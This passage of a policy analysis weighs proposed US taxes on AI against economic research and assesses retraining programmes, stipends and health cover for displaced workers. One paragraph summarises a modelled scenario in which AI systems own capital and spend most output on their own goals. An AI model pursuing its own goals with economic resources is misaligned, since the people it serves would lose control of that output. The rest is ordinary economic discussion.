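After the tax, the insurer still saves more than $39,000 a year, so the clerk still loses the job. The hospital's tool now costs more than it saves, so the hospital cancels the subscription and the nurses go back to writing their own notes. If the insurer's tool had saved only $300 a year, the tax would have preserved the clerk's job. A small tax changes only decisions that were already close, whether or not the tool replaces anyone.

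Falling prices could cancel even that effect. If the price of AI work halved every year, it would fall enough in about four weeks to offset the tax.

Congress could tax only the insurer's use, but that would raise the same problem of definition as Casar's rule for open-weight models. A tax on layoffs would miss companies that use AI instead of hiring. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, by Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, gives the example of a law firm that uses AI and hires fewer new lawyers without laying anyone off. The tax would also miss a new insurer that had never employed clerks, and that company could then undercut the older one. The paper considers a tax on machines doing work that Congress has reserved for people. That would treat both insurers alike, but lawmakers would struggle to agree on a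 list of tasks.

### The case against taxing what firms use

Both the insurer and the hospital use AI as an input, meaning something a firm buys to produce something else. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, governments should not tax inputs even when every other available tax also does some damage.

Suppose the insurer can process a claim with $8 of AI or $8.20 of a clerk's time. A 5% tax raises the AI price to about $8.42, so the insurer uses the clerk. Processing the claim now uses 20 cents more in resources, and the government collects nothing from it. On Diamond and Mirrlees's reasoning, the government would do better to let firms produce as cheaply as possible and then tax what people earn or buy.

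This is a strong argument against Schatz's tax, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The example assumes the clerk's time is worth $8.20 in another job. If the clerk would be unemployed instead, using AI may save society little or nothing. The proof also assumes the government can tax each kind of worker at a different rate, even when they earn the same amount. In practice, a claims clerk and a plumber who each earn $50,000 face the same income tax schedule.

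The loss is also small when the tax is low. If a 5% price rise reduced AI purchases by 5%, the standard estimate of the lost value would be about 3 cents per dollar raised. If a 20% rise reduced purchases by 20%, it would be over 12 cents. These estimates assume competitive markets and no other taxes, so the true losses could be higher.

### When economists would tax automation

*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) makes the best-known case for an exception. In its model, robots can replace routine workers but make non-routine workers more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it gives generous support to everyone on a low income, highly paid workers can cut their hours and claim it too. A tax on robots narrows the gap in hourly pay between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less tempting and allows the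 government to give routine workers more support.

In a version of the model fitted to US data, the best tax on robots is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. People in the model choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The tax protects those who chose routine work before automation became cheap, so it is no longer needed once they retire. A permanent tax would also weaken young people's incentive to train for non-routine work.

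That assumption is hard to reconcile with Schatz's plan, which would use the tax to pay for retraining. If displaced workers can learn new occupations, this argument for discouraging automation is weaker, although the retraining still needs funding. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument does not depend on a need for revenue. In their model, automation increases total tax revenue.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about production. They assume competitive markets and an income tax that treats all occupations alike. The right tax on a new technology then depends largely on how the technology changes wages at different levels of the income distribution, which researchers can measure.

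*Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) describes a published study that used evidence on industrial robots in the US to estimate that the best tax is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. That rate could fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may have less effect on wages. Werning said supporters of a steep robot tax were "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

These rates are close to those in Casar's bill and the invented schedule, but they don't justify either. The robot estimates are based on machines that mostly replaced factory workers and widened wage inequality. If AI mainly reduced the pay of well-paid office workers, it might narrow inequality, and the same method could then yield a lower tax or none. The tax in the robot models also applies to machines that compete with a particular group of workers, while Schatz's tax would cover the nurse's tool as well.

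*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a newer paper, models AI directly and divides workers into manual and cognitive. It finds that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which may happen once AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks. If that is right, Congress could write the tax now and have it start when there is evidence that office workers are moving into manual work. Schatz's outline, as reported, includes neither a delayed start nor an end date.

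### Whether the tax code favours machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the US taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Firms may therefore automate a task even when a person could do it at about the same cost before tax.

They prefer taxing labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%, which in their model would make a separate tax on automation unnecessary. If Congress left existing rates alone, an automation tax of 10.15% would raise employment by 1.14%. It would discourage firms from automating a task unless doing so cut the cost by more than 10.15%, and the insurer's tool saves far more than that.

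The estimates depend on how strongly people and investors respond to taxes, and they assume that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low. The automation tax that Acemoglu and colleagues describe would apply only when capital took over work in which people still had a comparative advantage. They find that cutting other capital taxes at the same time could even be worthwhile, because firms would then use more machines for work that machines do well. Their argument supports taxing the AI that replaces a clerk, if Congress can identify it, but gives little support to a tax on all AI revenue.

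In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, a Tax Foundation article, Muresianu denies that the tax code favours automation. He points out that firms can deduct wages in full, while for most of the code's history they had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. Wamhoff and colleagues reply that a firm can now deduct the full cost of a $500,000 machine immediately, even if it borrows the money and repays it over ten years. If the firm instead spends $500,000 on an employee over ten years, it can deduct that cost only gradually.

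Muresianu is right about machines bought with cash, because a firm deducts their cost when it pays, just as it deducts wages. If the firm borrows to buy the machine, the tax treatment favours the machine over the worker. But this dispute matters more for companies that build data centres than for the insurer, which deducts its AI subscription as an ordinary running cost.

Payroll tax makes more difference to the insurer than the AI tax would. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an op-ed in The American Prospect, Casar argues that replacing a worker gives a firm "functionally a tax break" because it no longer pays payroll tax. For a clerk earning $50,000, the employer's share is $3,825 a year. A 5% tax on the replacement tool would offset only about a seventh of that. The firm's net saving would be less than $3,825 even before the AI tax if employers already recover some of their payroll tax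 by paying lower wages.

### If AI could do most work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider AI that could do nearly all valuable work. Taxes on wages would then raise little, but people would still buy things, so the government could tax consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would apply this tax to AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a household's chatbot, and exempt those that businesses buy, such as the insurer's claims tool, for the same reason Diamond and Mirrlees gave. The insurer's customers might still pay tax on their policies.

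Schatz's outline contains no exemption for business purchases, and adding one would greatly reduce revenue. If businesses made 80% of purchases (a share assumed for illustration), the exemption would cut the combined tax base of OpenAI and Anthropic from $131 billion, at their latest run rates, to about $26 billion.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily. A rent is a return above what an investor needed to make the investment worthwhile, such as the extra profit from a monopoly. A tax on rents should not discourage the investment, whereas a tax on revenue applies even to a company that earns no rents. They note that chip makers may earn such rents. Schatz's tax would not apply directly to chip makers.

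The paper also covers a scenario in which AI systems own capital and spend most of the economy's output on their own goals. A tax on human consumption would then not reach most of that output. In the paper's simple model, the suggested tax on the AI systems' capital is around 4% a year. Schatz's outline includes nothing designed for that situation.

They do allow an exception for taxes that steer research. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggest taxing technology that replaces workers, so that developers have more reason to build tools that help workers. Such a tax works only while human labour has substantial value. Their argument therefore supports an early tax on tools like the insurer's, preferably with an exemption for the nurse's.

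*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) summarises another argument for taxing the replacement of workers, from Falk and Tsoukalas. When a firm lays people off, it keeps the savings on wages, but other firms lose some of those workers' spending. A tax could make the first firm take that loss into account. The argument is weaker if the workers soon find other jobs, or if a programme like Schatz's replaces much of their income. It also doesn't support taxing a tool that causes no layoffs.

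Governments may need extra revenue if automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. With hypothetical tax rates of 35% on labour and 20% on capital, moving 5% of national income from workers to owners of capital would reduce tax revenue by 0.75% of national income.

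In their main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but government deficits rise by nearly 1% of output if public services grow with demand, because tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If governments instead hold the real level of services fixed, deficits fall by 1.5% of output. The model leaves out any rise in unemployment, which would make government finances worse.

This partly answers Muresianu's argument that AI-driven growth should improve the US budget. Growth can raise revenue but still not cover everything voters expect. But a government that needs more money does not have to tax AI sales. Bastani and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Kleven and Zidar, which finds that taxes on labour income should be more progressive in response to automation. Congress could make that change without having to define AI.

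### Losing ground to China

Republican Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if the US taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He would rather have decisions about the technology made in America than in China.

Taxing sales by the customer's location would partly address this, because an American company could not escape the tax by moving abroad as long as the government could collect from sellers there.

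American AI companies would still have less money for research. At the invented rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe about 4.5% of their latest annualized revenue. That is a real cost for companies that depend on investors, but much smaller than their recent sales growth.

American firms that use AI could also fall behind foreign competitors that buy it untaxed. If AI companies passed on all of a 5% tax, total costs would rise by about 0.1% for a manufacturer where AI makes up 2% of costs, and by about 2% for a software company where it makes up 40%.

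Muresianu argues that slow adoption of technology has held countries back. He cites Federal Reserve research linking part of Europe's lag behind the US since 2000 to lower investment in new technology, and evidence that tariffs on capital goods slowed American growth in the 1890s. These examples show that slow adoption can do serious economic harm, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of a tax of a few per cent, because Europe's lag had many causes and tariffs on capital goods were often much higher.

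In the op-ed, Casar calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adapt. On China, he rejects a race in which workers in both countries lose, but that is a statement of priorities and does not answer Rounds's worry about which country will lead in AI. Both men assume the tax would noticeably slow adoption. At 3%, it would probably give workers only a little more time and help China only slightly. A rate high enough to save many jobs would make Rounds's objection much more serious.

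### Ordinary tax principles, profits and wealth

Muresianu also objects to designing taxes around extreme predictions that may not come true. He compares a tax meant to slow AI to one meant to slow the railways in the 19th century. He told Roll Call that the worst forecasts for jobs "haven't really materialized". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. But current job figures don't rule out larger losses later, and Casar would rather prepare for a crisis that never comes than be caught without a plan.

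Muresianu suggests alternatives that would make sense with or without AI, including a value-added tax, a larger deduction for training workers, and changes to unemployment insurance taxes, which currently rise after an employer lays off workers and so make employers wary of hiring. He criticises Korinek and Lockwood for proposing taxes on AI services, but they would confine those taxes to personal use for as long as people remain the main consumers. A value-added tax would treat AI in much the same way, so his position is closer to theirs than his article suggests.

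Muresianu favours taxing AI companies' gains through the existing corporate income tax, with full deductions for wages and investment so that the tax falls mainly on unusually high profits. In theory, companies cannot pass on such a tax, because it does not change the price that earns them the most profit. Casar objects in the op-ed that employers may lay off workers well before AI companies make a profit.

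Wamhoff and colleagues suggest taxing the owners of AI companies. AI shares can gain value for years before the companies make a profit, but shareholders usually owe no tax on those gains until they sell. Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on publicly traded shares every year. Owners of assets that are hard to value could wait until they sold, but would pay extra for the delay. Such a tax would apply to AI wealth without raising the price of the AI tools that clerks and nurses use. But it would raise less revenue when share prices fell, and Wamhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it faces legal and technical challenges.

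Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has broadly supported higher taxes. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that the "extreme levels of inequality" AI could cause "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He also warned billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get a badly designed one. His support is of some significance because his company and its shareholders would probably pay a lot under most of these plans. But the passages Roll Call quoted do not endorse a tax on AI revenue, and his argument about inequality supports a tax on large fortunes at least as well.

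## Retraining displaced workers with a stipend and health cover

Schatz's outline leaves open who could enrol in his retraining programme and what kind of course it would fund. The results of earlier programmes suggest that it should admit any displaced worker, whatever caused the layoff, and favour courses that employers help to design. On plausible assumptions, each place would cost about $43,300, including the living stipend and health cover, so the tax could fund places for only a minority of the people who lose long-held jobs in an ordinary year.

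### Who would qualify

Suppose an insurer lays off a claims clerk after buying an AI tool, a payroll officer after a merger and a branch manager after customers move online. All three need an income and may need a new occupation. If the law required proof that AI caused the layoff, only the clerk could qualify, and she would depend on evidence her employer holds. If the insurer also lost a large client and missed its profit target in the quarter it bought the tool, even its own managers might disagree about why she was laid off.

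A rule that admits any displaced worker avoids that dispute. It also avoids giving someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason, a disparity Leibenluft (2026) calls perverse in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that forecasts about particular jobs can be badly wrong. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. AI may still replace radiologists, but a retraining scheme written for them in 2016 would have wasted money.

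The main objection to a universal rule is its cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.6 million people who, between 2021 and 2023, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. That is almost 870,000 a year. Giving each year's group places at $43,300 each would cost about $37.5 billion, more than six times what OpenAI and Anthropic would owe a year at their latest run rates under the invented tax schedule. Many would not apply, but places for one in four would still cost $9.4 billion a year. A universal rule therefore needs a way to choose among applicants when money runs short.

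The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed a compromise in which the Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and officials would consult it along with information about each layoff. A list is quicker to apply than an inquiry into an employer's motives, but it would always be somewhat out of date, and workers in unlisted jobs would get nothing.

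Under the U.S. Senate text of Warner's workforce bill, workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of a job loss. The labor secretary would choose priority groups using unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and exposure to AI. Those groups include people whose hours or pay have fallen, recent graduates, and entry-level workers facing weak hiring, so the bill could help young people who were never hired.

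Schatz could combine Warner's priorities with a simple test of displacement. When someone claims unemployment benefit, the state already decides whether they lost the job through their own conduct. The retraining programme could accept that decision as proof, or a letter from the employer for people who never claimed.

### How Trade Adjustment Assistance chose whom to help

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. In its modern form, a group of workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department. An investigator then examined whether imports or offshoring had reduced the firm's sales or production. If the investigator certified the group, its members could apply for training and for cash payments while they trained. People who had lost their jobs to imports could get nothing if nobody filed a petition or the investigator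 was not convinced.

Approvals varied widely with the wording of the eligibility test and how strictly officials applied it. Leibenluft reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in each of the next two years. Service workers, such as call-centre staff, could not qualify until 2009.

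The programme did not reach most of the people it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 began training annually. Successful applicants often waited months or years after their layoff for help.

A test for job losses caused by AI would probably be harder to apply than one for losses caused by imports. An investigator could compare a factory's sales with import statistics, but customs records don't show whether a software subscription has replaced a clerk's work. An insurer might also have stopped hiring clerks a year before it laid anyone off.

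The programme lapsed in 2022, when Congress did not renew it, and now serves only workers approved earlier. Its funding had long depended on bargains over trade deals. In the 1980s, states had to apply for administrative money every year, which kept them from hiring permanent staff. A dedicated tax would give Schatz's programme steadier funding if the law released the money automatically. Warner's bill would put money in a fund but let the Labor Department spend only what Congress appropriated, so a budget dispute could still interrupt the spending.

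### What employers' reports could prove

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on 5 November 2025. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for that reason.

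Those figures could show which industries were cutting jobs and whether the cuts were accelerating. The count of unfilled vacancies would be especially useful, because payroll records cannot show why a firm stopped hiring. But the reports could not establish why any one person lost a job. If an insurer reported 400 layoffs "substantially" due to AI, that would be its own judgement about the total, and 900 former employees might each claim to be among the 400.

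Employers also have reasons to misreport. A company may overstate how many layoffs AI caused to impress investors with its use of the technology, or report none to avoid public anger. New York has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to a mass layoff, and in the first months no employer said it had. If a worker's stipend depended on that answer, the employer would in effect decide who received public money.

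Layoff notices could help displaced workers start retraining sooner. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' warning of a plant closure or mass layoff. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add a question about AI to the notice. Whatever the employer answered, the notice could prompt a job centre to contact the staff, so that they could choose a course before their wages stopped. People who lose their jobs in small layoffs would need another way to enter the programme.

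### Whether Trade Adjustment Assistance helped those it reached

The Labor Department commissioned the most widely cited evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012). It matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance and followed both groups for four years. By the end, participants had almost caught up with the comparison group in employment and earnings, but they had not recovered the income they gave up while training. The study estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

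That comparison may have understated the programme's benefits. The workers lost their jobs shortly before the 2007–09 recession, and trainees could spend two years or more on a course. When they finished, the job market was much weaker than when many of the comparison group had found work. Four years is also a short time to recover the cost of a long course.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers who were more alike. Some Labor Department investigators approved petitions much more readily than others, so similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions. Hyman used these differences to estimate the effect of approval from 20 years of Census records for about 300,000 workers.

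Workers who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, approved workers were also more likely to move and to change industry. The yearly advantage disappeared by the tenth year, though only in states with short courses. Hyman estimated an annual return of between 0% and 9.1%, after counting the cost of training and income support, and regarded that as a lower bound.

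Hyman's study is better evidence on whether the help worked, because its comparison depends less on why people chose to train. Its results apply most directly to workers with borderline petitions, whose approval could depend on which investigator handled them. Those workers may have differed from people with obvious claims. Both studies found that workers lost a lot of income during training, the period Schatz's stipend would cover.

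### The randomised trial of federally funded training

Local job centres offer most federally funded retraining, now under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 and previously under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a trial of the earlier system in 28 randomly selected areas. It enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers between November 2011 and April 2013, and assigned them at random to one of these packages:

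- basic services, such as job listings and a resource room
- basic services and individual help from staff
- basic services, individual help and access to federally funded training.

Access to funded training produced no detectable gain in earnings over 30 months. But the trial was a weak test of training itself, because half the people with access enrolled in a course and so did 41% of those offered only basic services and individual help, using their own money or other funding. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $3,000 a year, this nine-point difference in enrolment would raise average pay in the group with access by only $270 a year. For this reason, Mathematica calls its evidence on training inconclusive.

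Among people with access to funded training who studied for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it. That should still worry anyone drafting a retraining program, even though the courses may have taught useful skills.

Individual help did better, raising earnings over 30 months by $7,100, or 20%, compared with basic services alone, according to surveys. Official employment records put the gain at $3,300, or 7%, over 36 months. The lower figure is easier to believe because the extra help included an average of only 27 more minutes with staff, plus some workshops and skills assessments. Even so, Mathematica found that the extra tax revenue from those earnings more than covered the cost of the service.

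### Training built around an industry

The strongest results come from sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in an industry that is short of workers. Employers help plan the courses, and the programmes usually add coaching, help with job applications and practical support such as childcare. Independent evaluators have tested several programmes by randomly assigning suitable applicants to the training or to a control group.

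| Programme | People in the trial | Training | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma | 2,564 low-income adults | IT, healthcare, manufacturing, transport and environmental work | About 14% higher in the second year; 26% at the IT provider, Per Scholas |
| Project QUEST, in San Antonio | 410 low-income adults | Healthcare courses at community colleges, often lasting more than a year | About $5,000 a year higher in the sixth and ninth years |
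| Year Up, in several US cities | 2,544 people aged 18 to 24 | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, mostly in IT and business | Over 50% higher soon after the internship; roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year higher later |

The lasting gains from WorkAdvance were mainly at one provider, Per Scholas, which trains people for IT support jobs. Per Scholas had long experience in its industry and strong links with employers, so Congress could not expect to reproduce its results simply by funding more organisations to follow the same plan.

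Good programmes are also expensive. Year Up cost about $28,000 per participant, though employers who hosted interns paid more than half of it. The federal system spends about $500 million a year on vouchers for around 200,000 trainees, or about $2,500 each, according to figures cited in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026).

### Why the results differ

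Screening explains part of the gap, because WorkAdvance accepted only about one in five applicants after checking whether they had the basic skills and motivation to finish. The trials compared accepted applicants with one another, so their results hold for similar people but not for everyone who asks for help. In the federal trial, 77% of jobseekers had no education beyond high school and about a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. A programme open to all displaced workers would have to serve some people WorkAdvance would have turned away.

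Involving employers probably helps too. A firm that helped design a course is more likely to interview its graduates, and a provider that works with several firms will learn sooner when they stop hiring. Jacobs and Canedy examined 23 million records of people who used federal workforce services and found the best outcomes among apprentices, who already work for an employer. But employers select apprentices from those who apply, so some would have done well without the apprenticeship. Apprenticeships made up 2% of federal training in 2023–24.

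Many trainees in the sectoral trials had low-paid jobs or none, so a first job in IT support or nursing was a clear step up. A displaced worker is often trying to recover what they had. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that most of a displaced worker's financial loss comes from lower pay in the next job, not from time unemployed. A clerk who earned $50,000 and retrained for a job paying $42,000 might count as a success compared with someone who found work at $35,000, but would still earn $8,000 a year less than before.

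### Whether these results apply to office workers

The best direct evidence is encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only help with job searches. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work, while training for jobs that use AI contributed less.

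This was not a randomised trial, and people who signed up for a course may have been more determined than those who did not. Employers were also short of workers for much of 2022 and 2023, so it was an unusually good time to change occupation. Hyman's co-author told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed jobs in the sample were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. The results therefore apply fairly well to the claims clerk, but not to an accountant or a programmer with a much higher salary to replace.

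Most people who use the federal system do not make such a move. Jacobs and Canedy found that 45% returned to the industry they had left and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 5% of people in the records received any training, so the low rate of change partly reflects how little training the system offered. Their main measure tracks routine work, which earlier computers could automate, but someone who moved from routine clerical work to less routine office work might have become more exposed to AI. They also left out people with no recorded earnings afterwards, which makes the results look better than they were.

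The hardest part of retraining is now choosing which jobs to train people for. The training programs Per Scholas and Year Up succeeded by preparing people for entry-level IT and business jobs, but employment of young workers in many such occupations has since fallen. Healthcare looks safer for now because much of the work is physical and done in person. But Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of federal trainees go into low-paid support jobs such as nursing assistant. The typical registered nurse earned more than $90,000 in 2024, compared with just under $40,000 for the typical nursing assistant, but a nursing degree takes at least two years.

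Retraining could also work less well on a large scale. If a hospital has 50 vacancies and a local college trains 60 people, most graduates will find work, but if the college trains 600, they will compete with one another and with people who would have got those jobs without the programme. A large French experiment with job-search help for young graduates found that some of the participants' gains came at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where work was scarce. Trials that compare a few hundred trainees with a control group cannot show what would happen if hundreds of thousands of clerks retrained at once.

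Nobody can be sure which occupations AI will have taken over by 2028. Funding a series of short courses, and checking local vacancies before each one, would reduce the risk of workers spending two years training for the wrong occupation. But the gains Hyman found lasted longer in states with longer courses. A sensible compromise is to fund long courses for licensed occupations where employers have committed to hiring, and short courses for other occupations.

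### The stipend

A stipend lets people train who would otherwise have to take the first job they found. In the federal trial, some jobseekers with access to free training did not enrol because they needed to work. A stipend should also help people finish, since a student with rent to pay may leave when money runs out. How much it helps is uncertain, because the trials tested packages of training and support and none varied the stipend on its own.

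The illustrative stipend of $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, would replace 72% of the clerk's former $50,000 salary but only 30% of a programmer's former $120,000 salary. A flat amount is simple to administer and replaces the largest share of pay for low earners. A percentage of former pay would keep more people from missing mortgage payments, but the highest earners would receive the most money.

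The size of the stipend also affects when people return to work. Suppose the clerk is offered a job at $38,000 a year in the fourth month of her course. The job would pay $3,167 a month before tax, while staying on the course would give her $3,000 and health cover worth $700. Finishing the course might be sensible, or it might mean turning down a job as good as any she would find later. Letting people who leave early for work keep part of the remaining stipend would reduce that problem. Hyman found no evidence that Trade Adjustment Assistance payments led people to delay looking for work, but those payments were worth about $15,000 a year, less than half as much.

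Payments must last as long as the course. Before 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid people in full-time training for up to 104 weeks, plus another 26 if they needed remedial classes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which opposed renewing the programme. A nine-month limit would exclude most nursing degrees and steer people towards the short courses whose benefits faded in Hyman's study.

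The bill should also specify how the stipend fits with unemployment insurance. Under Wyden's draft, the clerk could receive about $720 a week in benefits, subject to her state's maximum. Adding a $3,000 monthly stipend would give her more than $1,400 a week, compared with the $960 she had earned at work. Starting the stipend when her benefits ended would avoid this overlap and let the same tax revenue support more workers.

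Some people would be better off without a training course. Experts who evaluated Trade Adjustment Assistance found that many workers took the payments without training, and Congress responded by tying the money more closely to enrolment. Leibenluft writes that this only partly worked, because many people could not find a good course or did not think one was worthwhile. For older workers, wage insurance is a promising alternative. The version Congress passed in 2009 paid workers over 50 up to $10,000 to cover part of the gap between their old pay and their pay in a new job.

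Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below that age limit. Eligibility raised the chance of being employed by 8% to 17% over the first two years and increased total earnings by $18,000 over four years. They estimated that it brought in more government revenue than it cost. A 58-year-old clerk might reasonably prefer taking a lower-paid job now, with $10,000 to supplement the wages, to spending nine months in a classroom, and Schatz could offer workers that choice.

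### Health cover

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, so a layoff can end a family's cover as well as its income. Brookings notes that even people who find another plan may have to leave their doctors if the new insurer doesn't cover visits to them. Someone in the middle of cancer treatment might take any job with insurance rather than retrain without it.

Congress created the Health Coverage Tax Credit in 2002 to help workers in the Trade Adjustment Assistance program pay for health insurance. The credit first covered 65% of the premium for an approved plan. Congress raised the share to 80% in 2009, later cut it to 72.5%, and let the credit expire at the end of 2021. Estimates from the mid-2000s suggest that well under a fifth of eligible workers used it.

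The remaining cost was one reason. With a $700 monthly premium, an unemployed worker still had to pay $245 after a 65% credit, or $140 after an 80% credit. Workers also had to choose an approved plan, prove to several agencies that they qualified, and often pay the full premium until the advance payments began. At $700 a month, a newly unemployed worker who waited two months would have had to pay $1,400.

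Paying insurers directly would work better. Federal law already lets many people keep their former employer's plan for up to 18 months if they pay the full premium and a small fee. For up to six months in 2021, the federal government paid that whole cost for eligible people who had lost jobs or hours, and employers or insurers reclaimed the money through their taxes. Schatz could use the same method for trainees, but the bill would also need to cover premiums on the Affordable Care Act exchanges for those whose former employer had gone out of business and ended its plan.

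The stipend could make some trainees ineligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In most states, a single adult qualifies with an income of up to about $1,800 a month. A $3,000 stipend would put a trainee over that limit if it counted as income, and the retraining programme would then have to pay for insurance that Medicaid had been providing. Congress could avoid this by excluding the stipend from the income test.

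### How the rival training plans compare

Warner's bill has the most detailed training provisions. It would fund individual training accounts, which work like vouchers, and grants to partnerships of employers, unions, colleges and other local bodies. Partnerships would get priority if their employers committed to interviewing, hiring or promoting people who finished the training. This follows the sectoral model closely. Colleges and training companies that wanted voucher money would have to provide evidence on completion, employment and earnings. That evidence would help people choose among the more than 75,000 courses now open to voucher holders.

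The bill is weaker on living costs. It lists housing, childcare, transport and health benefits among its support services but provides no regular stipend. Under one of its grant schemes, students would pay a third of a course's cost when they enrolled and another third if they dropped out. The clerk would need $3,333 to start a $10,000 course, more than a month of the illustrative stipend, and would owe the same again if she left. The charge would deter people who could not risk the debt, though it might also discourage frivolous enrolment.

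Warner would also pay employers to retrain staff whose jobs AI was changing, provided the employers set staff retention targets and repaid the money if they broke the agreement. Schatz's outline includes nothing similar. Retraining the clerk for another job at the insurer would spare her a period of unemployment, but the public might pay for training that the insurer would have provided anyway.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his office. "Jobseekers" could include people who haven't been displaced, such as graduates looking for a first job. Support for communities would matter in a town that depended on one large call centre. The summary doesn't specify a stipend or length of training, so Schatz could copy less from it than from Warner's text.

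Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying help. The think tank had published Leibenluft's principles for such programmes in March. He favours a strong basic package for all displaced workers, extra support for those facing unusual harm from AI, and a legal limit on how long applicants can wait. Like Schatz, he wants to combine income support with training, but he is wary of large vouchers because weakly regulated for-profit colleges have a poor record.

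Leibenluft also suggests a fund that grows with displacement, possibly paid for by taxes on those who profit most from AI. That is close to Schatz's plan. In 1974, Congress created a similar trust fund, meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect.

### What each place would cost

Suppose, using invented amounts, that a worker trains for nine months with a $3,000 monthly stipend, $700 a month in health cover and $10,000 in tuition. The stipend comes to $27,000 and the health cover to $6,300, so with tuition the package costs $43,300 per worker. A budget of $1.18 billion a year, the tax on one company with $30 billion of AI revenue under the invented schedule, could support about 27,000 people. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the package at a time.

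| Illustration | Cost per worker | People supported by $1.18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-month package | $43,300 | 27,000 |
| Stipend of $2,000 a month | $34,300 | 34,000 |
| Family health cover at $2,250 a month | $57,250 | 21,000 |
| Unemployment insurance replaces the first six months of stipend | $25,300 | 47,000 |
| Two-year course with $20,000 tuition | $108,800 | 11,000 |

The family premium is close to the 2025 average for employer plans, and $700 is slightly below the average for a single person. Health cover could therefore become one of the largest costs if many trainees had children. Using unemployment insurance would let the tax support more people, but much of the money saved would instead be paid by state unemployment funds.

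These figures leave out the cost of administration and of people who drop out. In the federal trial, 50% of jobseekers with access to funded training started a course and 39% completed one. At that rate, each person who finished could cost up to $55,500, depending on how early the others left.

Even a good programme would cost the government money. If trainees gained $5,000 a year, as in Project QUEST, their extra earnings would take almost nine years to match the $43,300, and the Treasury would collect only part of those earnings in tax. But the stipend also supports people while they have no wage, so Congress should not expect higher earnings alone to justify its full cost.

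The $5.9 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic might owe together would fund about 136,000 retraining places, leaving nothing for subsidised public jobs. If AI displaced a million people in a year and all of them enrolled, the programme would cost $43.3 billion.

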